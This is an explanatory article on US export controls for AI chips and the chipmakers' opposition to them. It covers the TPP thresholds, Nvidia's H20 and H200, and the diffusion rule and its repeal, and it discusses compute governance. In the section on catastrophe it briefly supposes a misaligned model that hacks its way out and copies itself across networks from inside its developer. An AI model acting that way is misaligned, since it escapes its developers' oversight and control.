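# Chipmaker opposition to AI export controls and chip location verification

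## AI chips, export controls and governing AI through computing power

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. In October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful of these chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has opposed many of these rules, and so have its smaller rival AMD and the industry's trade association. They have also fought proposals for location verification, which would let a seller or a government check where an exported chip is without relying on its owner's word.

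Money and military rivalry drive most of this dispute, but it is also relevant to research on preventing AI catastrophes. Much of that research treats computing power, or "compute", as the part of AI development that governments can most easily control, though they need to know who has the chips to do so.

### What AI chips are and who makes them

Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), designed to draw images for video games. Drawing a scene and running a neural network both require huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, and a GPU does thousands of them at once. Researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues attribute the start of the deep learning era to that switch in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training, in which a model learns from data, is the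 largest single computing job. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation each time, but there are so many users that inference accounts for most AI computing.

No single chip can train a leading model. Developers link tens of thousands of them in one data centre, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. So it matters how fast a chip calculates, passes data to other chips (its interconnect speed) and reads its own memory. US regulators have limited some of these speeds but not others, which let Nvidia redesign its products around the limits.

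In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 per cent. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The biggest buyers of these chips are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and most AI developers rent chips from them.

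Nvidia's lead comes partly from its software platform, CUDA. Programmers have written AI code for it since the field first turned to GPUs, and moving to a rival's chip means rewriting and retuning much of that code. Nvidia also has an advantage in volume. According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, the Chinese company Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips legally reached China that year. In a 2026 comparison, Epoch AI still put Huawei behind in both performance per chip and number of chips, with US export controls limiting it on both.

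### How US export controls work

US export controls usually require exporters to get permission before a sale, and seldom ban the sale outright. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and know-how, and anyone exporting a listed item must check whether its destination requires a licence. To simplify this, BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns for the US government, and A:5 and A:6 cover allies and close partners.

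Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the customer as well as the country. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes that it considers a risk, and selling to one of them can require a licence even when selling to another buyer in the same country does not.

BIS also announces in advance how it will review license applications. Exporters should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" and an approval under a "presumption of approval". Officials decide other applications case by case.

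### The 2022 rule and the first chips built to fit

The Commerce Department began its controls on AI chips with private letters. In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD disclosed the restrictions on their most advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100, and Nvidia estimated that it could lose $400 million of Chinese sales in one quarter (Silicon UK, *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*). On October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

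Under this rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached both a processing score of 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications. It also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List and extended the rule to chips made abroad with American technology. Without this extension, the rule would have missed most of the chips it targeted, because they are made in Taiwan.

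The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and human rights reasons for its chip export rule. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Thea Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary for export administration, told companies that the government now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, rather than just staying somewhat ahead as before. When a company asked how the rule defined artificial intelligence, Kendler answered that it did not; BIS had based the control on the chip's technical parameters.

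A company can design around technical parameters, and Nvidia did so within weeks. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so bringing it below either one was enough. Manufacturers build spare circuits into each chip, along with tiny fuses that they can blow to switch off defective parts. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, testified to Congress that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow the interconnect and left the processing power unchanged. The resulting chip, the A800, had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes a second, according to Guru3D. In March 2023 Nvidia began marketing the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer flagship, the H100.

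A slower interconnect is a handicap when thousands of chips work on one model, but good engineers can recover some of the loss. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* notes that H800s were on sale for nearly seven months, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later cut-down chip, the H20. The models startled officials in Washington. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem internally by December 2022, but it did not change the limits until October 2023. By then BIS accepted that the chips still on sale to China could train AI models almost as well as the best chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

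### Total processing performance and the 2023 rule

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the interconnect limit disappeared. A chip's raw processing power could now trigger the licence requirement by itself. BIS named the score "total processing performance", or TPP, and defined it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the figure, in trillions of operations per second, that manufacturers list on datasheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, usually about twice as fast at half the length, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

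The H100, for example, performs 989.4 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, according to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who publishes reference notes on these chips. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. At 8 bits the chip performs 1,978.9 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives the same TPP. NVIDIA's own datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations at 16 bits, but an asterisk notes that this is with "sparsity", a shortcut for models in which many of the numbers are zero. NVIDIA explains that sparsity doubles the standard rate. BIS counts only the standard, or dense, rate, so anyone calculating TPP from the datasheet has to halve the 16-bit figure.

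The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is 2,368 at either precision.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Otherwise a designer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each safely under 4,800, and sold the customer more of them. The two measures combine as follows for chips meant for data centres:

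| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | a licence or a notification |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | a licence or a notification |

The notification route lets a company tell BIS about a planned sale instead of submitting a full application. It also covers powerful gaming chips, which BIS did not want to treat like data-centre hardware.

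The H100's score is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit. The Institute for Progress describes it as almost ten times over the threshold because it measures from 1,600, the lowest score at which any restriction can apply.

The new rule also covered more countries than the 2022 rule, which had applied only to China. It applied to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also count as allies. Nvidia told its investors that these included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and that the A800 and H800 now needed licences along with the A100 and H100; Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* reprints the filing. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere it mostly presumed approval, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in an embargoed country,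 so a Chinese firm could not get around the rule by opening an office in Dubai.

### The H20

Rhodium Group's *All In* interpreted the 2023 package as a warning to chip designers not to make special products for China, because the rules would be updated to cover them. Nvidia still designed three new models for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Within weeks of the package, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* published their specifications, which were just within the limits on both performance and density.

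Nvidia designed the H20 closely around the text of the export rules. Its TPP of 2,368 is about one per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is still above 1,600, Nvidia also had to keep its performance density below 3.2, which at that TPP requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, with nearly half of the processing units switched off. This gives it a density of about 2.9. A chip with the same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have been cheaper to make but subject to the controls.

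BIS had also stopped limiting interconnect speed, so Nvidia could raise it again. The H20's interconnect runs at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's and more than double the A800's. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, which matters because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that the H20 would run large language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, with less than a sixth of its TPP. TPP is a decent guide to how useful a chip is for training but can be badly wrong for inference, which made the H20 worth fighting over in 2025.

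The chip industry's main argument against the controls had already appeared in the public comments on the 2022 rule, where a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting US firms at a disadvantage and was keeping the controls as narrow as it could. Sastry and colleagues report a related worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, and they mention an advanced chip found in a Huawei phone in 2023. They also report the counterargument that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022. The phone chip is consistent with both views, so it does little to show which is right.

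### The case for governing AI through compute

BIS wrote its rules to keep China's military behind. Researchers who worry about AI itself had meanwhile come to focus on the same chips for different reasons. The longest statement of their argument is by Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes.

The computing power, or compute, that developers use to train notable AI models has doubled about every six months since 2010, growing some 350 million times in 13 years. Better chips explain only part of this, because the computation that a dollar buys takes two years or more to double. Most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They keep buying them because measured performance improves smoothly and fairly predictably as compute, data and model size grow together. Anyone who wants to build a frontier model therefore needs a great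 many chips, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government can use that need to govern AI.

Compute is detectable because a cluster for training large models fills an industrial building and uses as much electricity as a town. Only around 140 data centres in the largest size class existed in 2023. Somebody could hide one underground, but this would be hard and expensive. A satellite photograph cannot, however, distinguish AI work from ordinary web hosting.

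Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, once algorithms or data are published, anyone can copy them for free. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Computing power can be measured. Officials can count chips and look up their specifications, which makes a score like total processing performance (TPP) possible. There is no comparable unit for the talent of a research team.

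The fourth reason is that the supply chain runs through very few companies. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. One company also dominates design and a single company supplies the key machines, so a government that can influence a handful of firms can influence nearly all the world's supply.

This kind of control could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer chips towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. The paper's ideas include an international registry of AI chips, identity checks on large cloud customers, and hardware that will not run a very large training job until several parties agree. The authors disagree about which of these would be wise, and they list ways the whole approach could fail or do harm. A modest version already existed when they wrote, because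 President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told US developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached.

Sastry and colleagues think regulating how people use finished models would be necessary, but not enough without regulating development too. A trained model is a file, and a few dozen chips may be enough to run a copy. If thieves steal it or the developer posts it online, no regulator can find every machine it runs on. They compare compute to uranium and to the precursor chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts, which are ingredients that governments control because it is too late once the weapon exists.

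### What "catastrophe" means here

This literature is about much larger harms than biased hiring software or chatbots that make up facts. Sastry and colleagues list biological weapons, widespread surveillance that a government could use to oppress its population, mass influence campaigns and threats to international stability. The most extreme harms they list are human disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to direct their own future, and extinction.

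Some of these harms need a malicious person, such as someone who uses a model to design a new pathogen. Others come from misalignment, where the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that is good enough at hacking might copy itself from network to network like a computer worm. It could do this from inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it, which is another reason these authors want some control over training.

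Export controls and AI safety proposals both address weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise their aims differ. Keeping H100s out of China does not restrain a careless developer in California, and a shortage of chips does not necessarily make a Chinese laboratory more careful. Sastry and colleagues cite the export controls as evidence that governments can already act on compute, but decline to call the controls wise or effective. A treaty limiting dangerous training runs would still need much of what BIS was already trying to build for export control: an agreed way to score chips, an agency able to refuse a sale, and a way to know where chips go after they are sold.

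## The AI diffusion rule and its repeal, January to May 2025

One week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended its AI chip controls from a few dozen countries to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so exporters never had to comply with its main limits.

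### Three groups of countries

BIS designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from the military and intelligence services of certain countries. The diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips, wherever they went. BIS wanted the clusters that can train frontier models to stay in places where theft and misuse were unlikely. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. It therefore required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, but exempted the sales it considered least risky. BIS kept its 2023 cut-off for the most powerful chips, and Nvidia's H20 was below it.

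The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and journalists soon called tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in these countries could buy chips there without a licence once they signed a certificate. They had to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders, and not to rent them to outsiders for training a model above a certain size. BIS included the promise about renting because a customer can use a chip over the internet from another country.

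BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country went into a middle group, which was the subject of most of the argument. This group included India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore and, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, close US partners such as Israel, Mexico, Poland and Switzerland.

### The cap of 50,000 chips

BIS gave each country in the middle group an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. It would presume approval of licence applications until the chips licensed for a country added up to that total, and refuse applications after that. The H100's TPP is about 15,830, so the cap in H100s was:

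790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900

The law firm Perkins Coie also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country in total over the three years. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security assurances could get up to twice that many. Because BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a country that chose chips twice as powerful would have got half as many.

Fifty thousand chips would fill two and a half clusters the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip H100 cluster, which is not much for a country the size of India. But many chips would not have counted towards the cap. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it bought them directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor. The hardware site 3DTested notes that these small orders would not have counted towards the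 national cap. Nor would chips that private companies were storing or building into servers before reselling them.

Data-centre operators could get far more chips by applying to become "validated end users", which BIS approved after checking their security and their ties to embargoed countries. A company from the top group of countries could apply for universal status, which let it build data centres in most of the world under a single approval. It could place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top group, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

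National status was open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo. An operator with this status received a separate allowance for each country where it was approved, and the allowance rose over time. BIS set these allowances to keep an operator's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

| Allowance in a middle-group country | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
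|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| All licensed sales under the national cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The national cap after government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One operator with national status, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One operator with national status, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027 a single approved operator could have held more than six times the national cap, and a country could have had several such operators. The cap was in effect a limit on buyers that BIS had not vetted. How much the rule would have hurt sales therefore depended on how quickly BIS approved operators, but the rule was repealed before the effect could be measured.

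### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model, one whose weights are unpublished, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS would by default refuse licences for companies from outside the top group.

BIS was stricter with model weights than with chips because a terrorist group that obtained the weights file once could keep the model's abilities permanently and more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Companies from the top group could still store their weights in a middle-group country if the data centre met certain security standards. The rule put no new restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet without getting its weights.

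BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, from the control. It knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved. The control also applied to foreign developers if they had trained their models on chips subject to US export rules.

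BIS claimed that one benefit of the rule was that slowing the spread of the most advanced model weights and the largest clusters would give people time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the technology became widespread. Sastry and colleagues had made a similar case for compute governance a year earlier, though the rule put no limits on training inside the United States.

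### The companies' objections

Nvidia responded on January 13, one week before Trump's inauguration, with a statement on its blog by Ned Finkle, its vice-president of government affairs. Finkle called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass", wrote that it would do nothing for US security, and accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes". He also praised the first Trump administration twice and looked forward to a return to better policies.

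Finkle also complained that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. This was misleading. The worldwide licence requirement covered the most powerful gaming chips, but BIS had widened an existing exception to let sellers ship them to any country outside the embargoed group without applying for a licence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, AMD and other American chip companies, responded the same day. *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) criticised the "onerous licensing requirements" that the rule put on chip exports around the world. Oracle, which buys AI chips in bulk for its cloud business, made the angriest attacks. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, had started in December with *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), which called the plan the worst government technology idea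 in history, worse than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s scheme for encryption that the US government could unlock.

John Neuffer, the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, said the government had rushed the rule out "without any meaningful input from industry", according to Mobile World Live. BIS partly supports this claim, as it describes a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and unnamed technical experts, but mentions no companies. The industry did know about the plan in advance, however. Five trade associations, among them CCIA (2025), wrote to the administration about it in December, and Breaking Defense (2025) inferred that Glueck had read a near-final draft by January 5.

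BIS defended the process by saying it had delayed compliance by 120 days so that companies could study the rule and comment. But it set the comment deadline for May 15, the day compliance began, which left no time to act on comments that arrived near the deadline. Finkle's complaint that the rule had skipped "proper legislative review" is weaker, because Congress had already given BIS the power to issue such rules without consulting the public first, in a law that Trump signed in 2018.

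The commercial objection was that the rule would reduce American companies' sales in friendly countries. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States. Before the rule, Nvidia could sell H100s to a Polish or Mexican company without a licence. BIS replied that the national caps left enough chips to develop any model short of the frontier, and that larger buyers could apply for approved status.

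Defenders of the rule also argued that it would affect few countries, since most AI data centres were in the United States and the top group. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* rejects this argument, citing Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. CSIS is right. BIS wanted to stop large, unvetted clusters from growing in places like Malaysia, so the small number already there is a poor measure of the sales at stake. But American cloud companies with universal status could also have built in Malaysia, so Nvidia might have recovered some of the lost local sales by selling to Amazon or Microsoft.

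The diffusion rule also added paperwork. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck recalled a Washington saying that a regulation does harm in proportion to the number of acronyms it creates. The rule added AIA, ACM, LPP, UVEU and NVEU. BIS estimated that companies would have to make about 800 extra submissions, and allowed half an hour for a licence application and an hour and a half for the forms that go with an exception. Even if every submission took the longer time, the total would be 1,200 hours for the whole industry.

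This estimate far understates what the rule would have cost, because it counts only the time spent filling in forms. An operator seeking approved status also had to meet security standards and go through a review by several government departments, and one with universal status had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre. BIS could fairly answer that much of the complexity came from the exceptions, which it had added to spare companies from applying for licences. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS on April 15 to "rethink" the rule, calling it too complicated and far-reaching.

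The companies' argument with the most appeal in Washington was that the rule would help China, because customers who could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Breaking Defense compared this to the drone market, which Chinese manufacturers arguably took over after the United States limited its own exports. Glueck went further and wrote that the plan "guarantees" that most advanced AI work around the world would go to China.

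BIS's published reasoning hardly deals with Chinese chips. BIS assumed that nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without the chips it controlled. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said only that the policy had to take account of "the capabilities of our adversaries", in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. In the short run BIS had the better case. Huawei's reported output in 2024 was a fraction of what Nvidia legally sold in China, so Huawei could hardly supply the Chinese market, let alone export to countries such as Malaysia or Poland. The critics were predicting what would happen in later years, when Huawei might have chips to spare, and nothing that had happened by early 2025 could prove them right or wrong.

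CSIS made a similar argument about open models rather than Huawei. Countries in the middle group would be short of chips and unable to hold the best American model weights, so they would have more reason to build on open models, and China contributes more of those than any other country. The rule did little to prevent this because BIS had chosen not to restrict open models.

### The Trump administration's withdrawal

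On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it was dropping the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had told enforcement staff not to apply it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler said the administration rejected Biden's attempt to impose "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies" on Americans. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Commerce also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

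In the meantime, BIS issued three guidance documents, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes. In one, BIS warned companies about letting Chinese developers use American chips to train AI models. In another, it told sellers how to spot customers who might divert chips to forbidden buyers. In the third, it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US law, because it presumed that the chips already violated export rules. This made Chinese chips riskier to buy, which addressed the companies' worry about Chinese competition, though not in the way they had asked for.

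None of the documents capped the number of chips a country could have. In practice exporters went back to the 2023 controls.

The diffusion rule still legally existed, though, because BIS had announced its decision in a press release but had not published the regulation needed to repeal the rule. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee in June that she would advise companies to keep complying with the published rules. "Either fix it or don't," she said, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

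BIS did not fix it that year. On February 26, 2026, it sent a draft rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had listed a plan to rescind only "portions" of the diffusion rule and add a more streamlined system. A US official told Reuters that the draft never got past an early stage, Tom's Hardware reported.

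Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect a year after Commerce had stopped enforcing it. GAO also concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only announcing the start of a process.

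### Did lobbying cause the repeal?

The chip companies got most of what they had asked for, and the administration used their arguments. The research firm Kharon noted that BIS's stated reasons were in line with the industry's criticisms, and the National Law Review described the repeal as "in line with, if not in response to" the industry's calls. The timing is also consistent with industry influence. *America Last?* (2025), which Glueck published two weeks after the inauguration, renewed his attack on the rule and argued that Silicon Valley and Washington's China hawks wanted the same thing. The Semiconductor Industry Association made its appeal four weeks before the repeal was announced.

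This is weak evidence that lobbying caused the repeal, however, because officials who already disliked the rule would have given much the same reasons. Its complexity and the friction it caused with allies were the obvious objections. Fortune, citing the New York Times, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied the Biden administration against the rule and failed. The companies' arguments barely changed between January and May, but Trump had replaced Biden as president, and Kessler's statement presented the repeal as a rejection of Biden's policy.

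The new administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule, so it was not simply doing what Nvidia wanted. The industry was also divided. Some frontier developers, notably Anthropic, had asked for tighter controls, so any decision would go against some companies' wishes.

The administration may also have repealed the rule to gain bargaining power. The diffusion rule fixed in advance how many chips each country could have, which left a president with less to offer in negotiations. In May 2025, the law firm Steptoe reported speculation that the administration would include chip access in its trade talks, and that countries outside the top group might get better terms as a result. The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 makes this motive more plausible, because according to Tom's Hardware it would have required investments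 from foreign companies. 3DTested thought that parts of the proposed system would be even more burdensome than the diffusion rule. The draft therefore suggests that the administration wanted more than to reduce chipmakers' paperwork.

Lobbying probably helped bring about the repeal, since it gave a new administration ready-made arguments against a rule that had not yet started to operate. But the same lobbying had failed a few months earlier, and Trump's officials had their own reasons to get rid of the rule.

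## The fight over selling chips to China, April 2025 to January 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip freely in China. By January 2026 it had allowed H20 sales again, asked for a share of the proceeds, and opened the way to licences for the H200, a chip nearly seven times as powerful. Nvidia argued throughout that the United States gains more by selling to China than by refusing. In 2026 the Chinese government turned away most of the H200s that Washington was willing to let China buy.

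### The H20 ban and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The H20 was just under the limits in the 2023 rule, which had not changed. The government instead imposed the requirement on Nvidia directly, much as it had with the A100 in 2022. Designing the chip to fit the published rules had kept it legal for about a year and a half, but did not protect Nvidia once officials objected to the chip.

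Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion after it. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had already committed to buy. Without the notice, the H20 would have brought in about $7.1 billion, or 15 per cent of the company's revenue for the quarter. Normal demand may have been lower, since Chinese customers who expected a ban had a reason to stock up.

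Three months later the administration "quietly reversed its policy", as Becher puts it in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The government kept the licence requirement and only promised to grant the licences, so it could still attach conditions to them, which it did in August.

### A 15 per cent share for the government

The administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip and AMD its MI308 to approved Chinese buyers if the companies gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Both were reduced-performance chips made for the Chinese market.

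Nobody seemed to know how the payment would work. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in late August that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

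Nvidia's H20 revenue under the new licences was roughly $50 million in total, according to a summary of its next quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). That is 2.5 per cent of the low end of Nvidia's estimate, and 15 per cent of the revenue would have been $7.5 million.

The deal was strange as security policy. Export controls assume that some buyers are dangerous to sell to, and a 15 per cent payment to the US Treasury does not make them less dangerous. If the H20 was harmless, Nvidia should not have had to pay at all. The deal makes more sense as a tax on a trade that the government had decided to tolerate. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration was slow to put the arrangement into a regulation and chose a different method for the next chip.

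Critics thought the administration should not bargain over export controls. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies go abroad too. It had a point about the H20, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until Trump's officials intervened.

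### The H200 and the 25 per cent tariff

Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The announcement also covered AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra.

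This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,830, which is 6.7 times the H20's. Before this concession, a company applying to send such a chip to China could expect a refusal.

Trump called the 25 per cent a tariff, and the government arranged the sales so that it was, at least in form, a tax on imports. Nvidia would normally have no reason to bring Taiwanese-made chips for Chinese customers to America. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that under the new arrangement the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government could charge the tariff as they entered. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips alongside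 the new export policy, using the same performance thresholds.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to customers in China or Macau, provided that they meet two limits:

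- TPP must be below 21,000.
- Total memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The second limit is on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not restrict. BIS seems to have set both limits to fit products already on sale. AMD lists the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200's is 4,800, well below the limit.

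Even if a chip meets both limits, the exporter must certify several things before BIS decides whether to approve the export. Without those certifications, the presumption of denial applies again.

The volume cap is the most important condition. For any one chip, the total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of that shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts American sales from the day a chip first went on the market, so an established product like the H200 began with a large allowance. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could have applied to send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. That is ten times the three-year cap that the diffusion rule had set for countries like India and Poland.

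The cap also discourages chips made specially for China. A product's allowance is half of its American sales, so a product with no American customers has no allowance. Nvidia could not have used this route for a new version of the A800 or H800.

The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Congress had been considering a bill with a similar aim, the GAIN AI Act. Taken literally, the condition is hard to meet when chips are scarce. On its November 2025 earnings call, two months before the rule, Nvidia reported that the cloud providers were sold out, according to VectorShift's summary. If American customers are waiting for every advanced chip that TSMC can make, any H200 built for China uses capacity that could have served one of them. BIS reserved the right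 to check exporters' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", and the condition's effect depends largely on how thorough those checks are.

An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale must test every shipment there before export. It confirms that the chips perform as the application describes, including their TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, and it may test a sample from each batch. The testing makes it difficult to pass off a stronger chip as an H200, but it doesn't establish where the chip goes afterwards.

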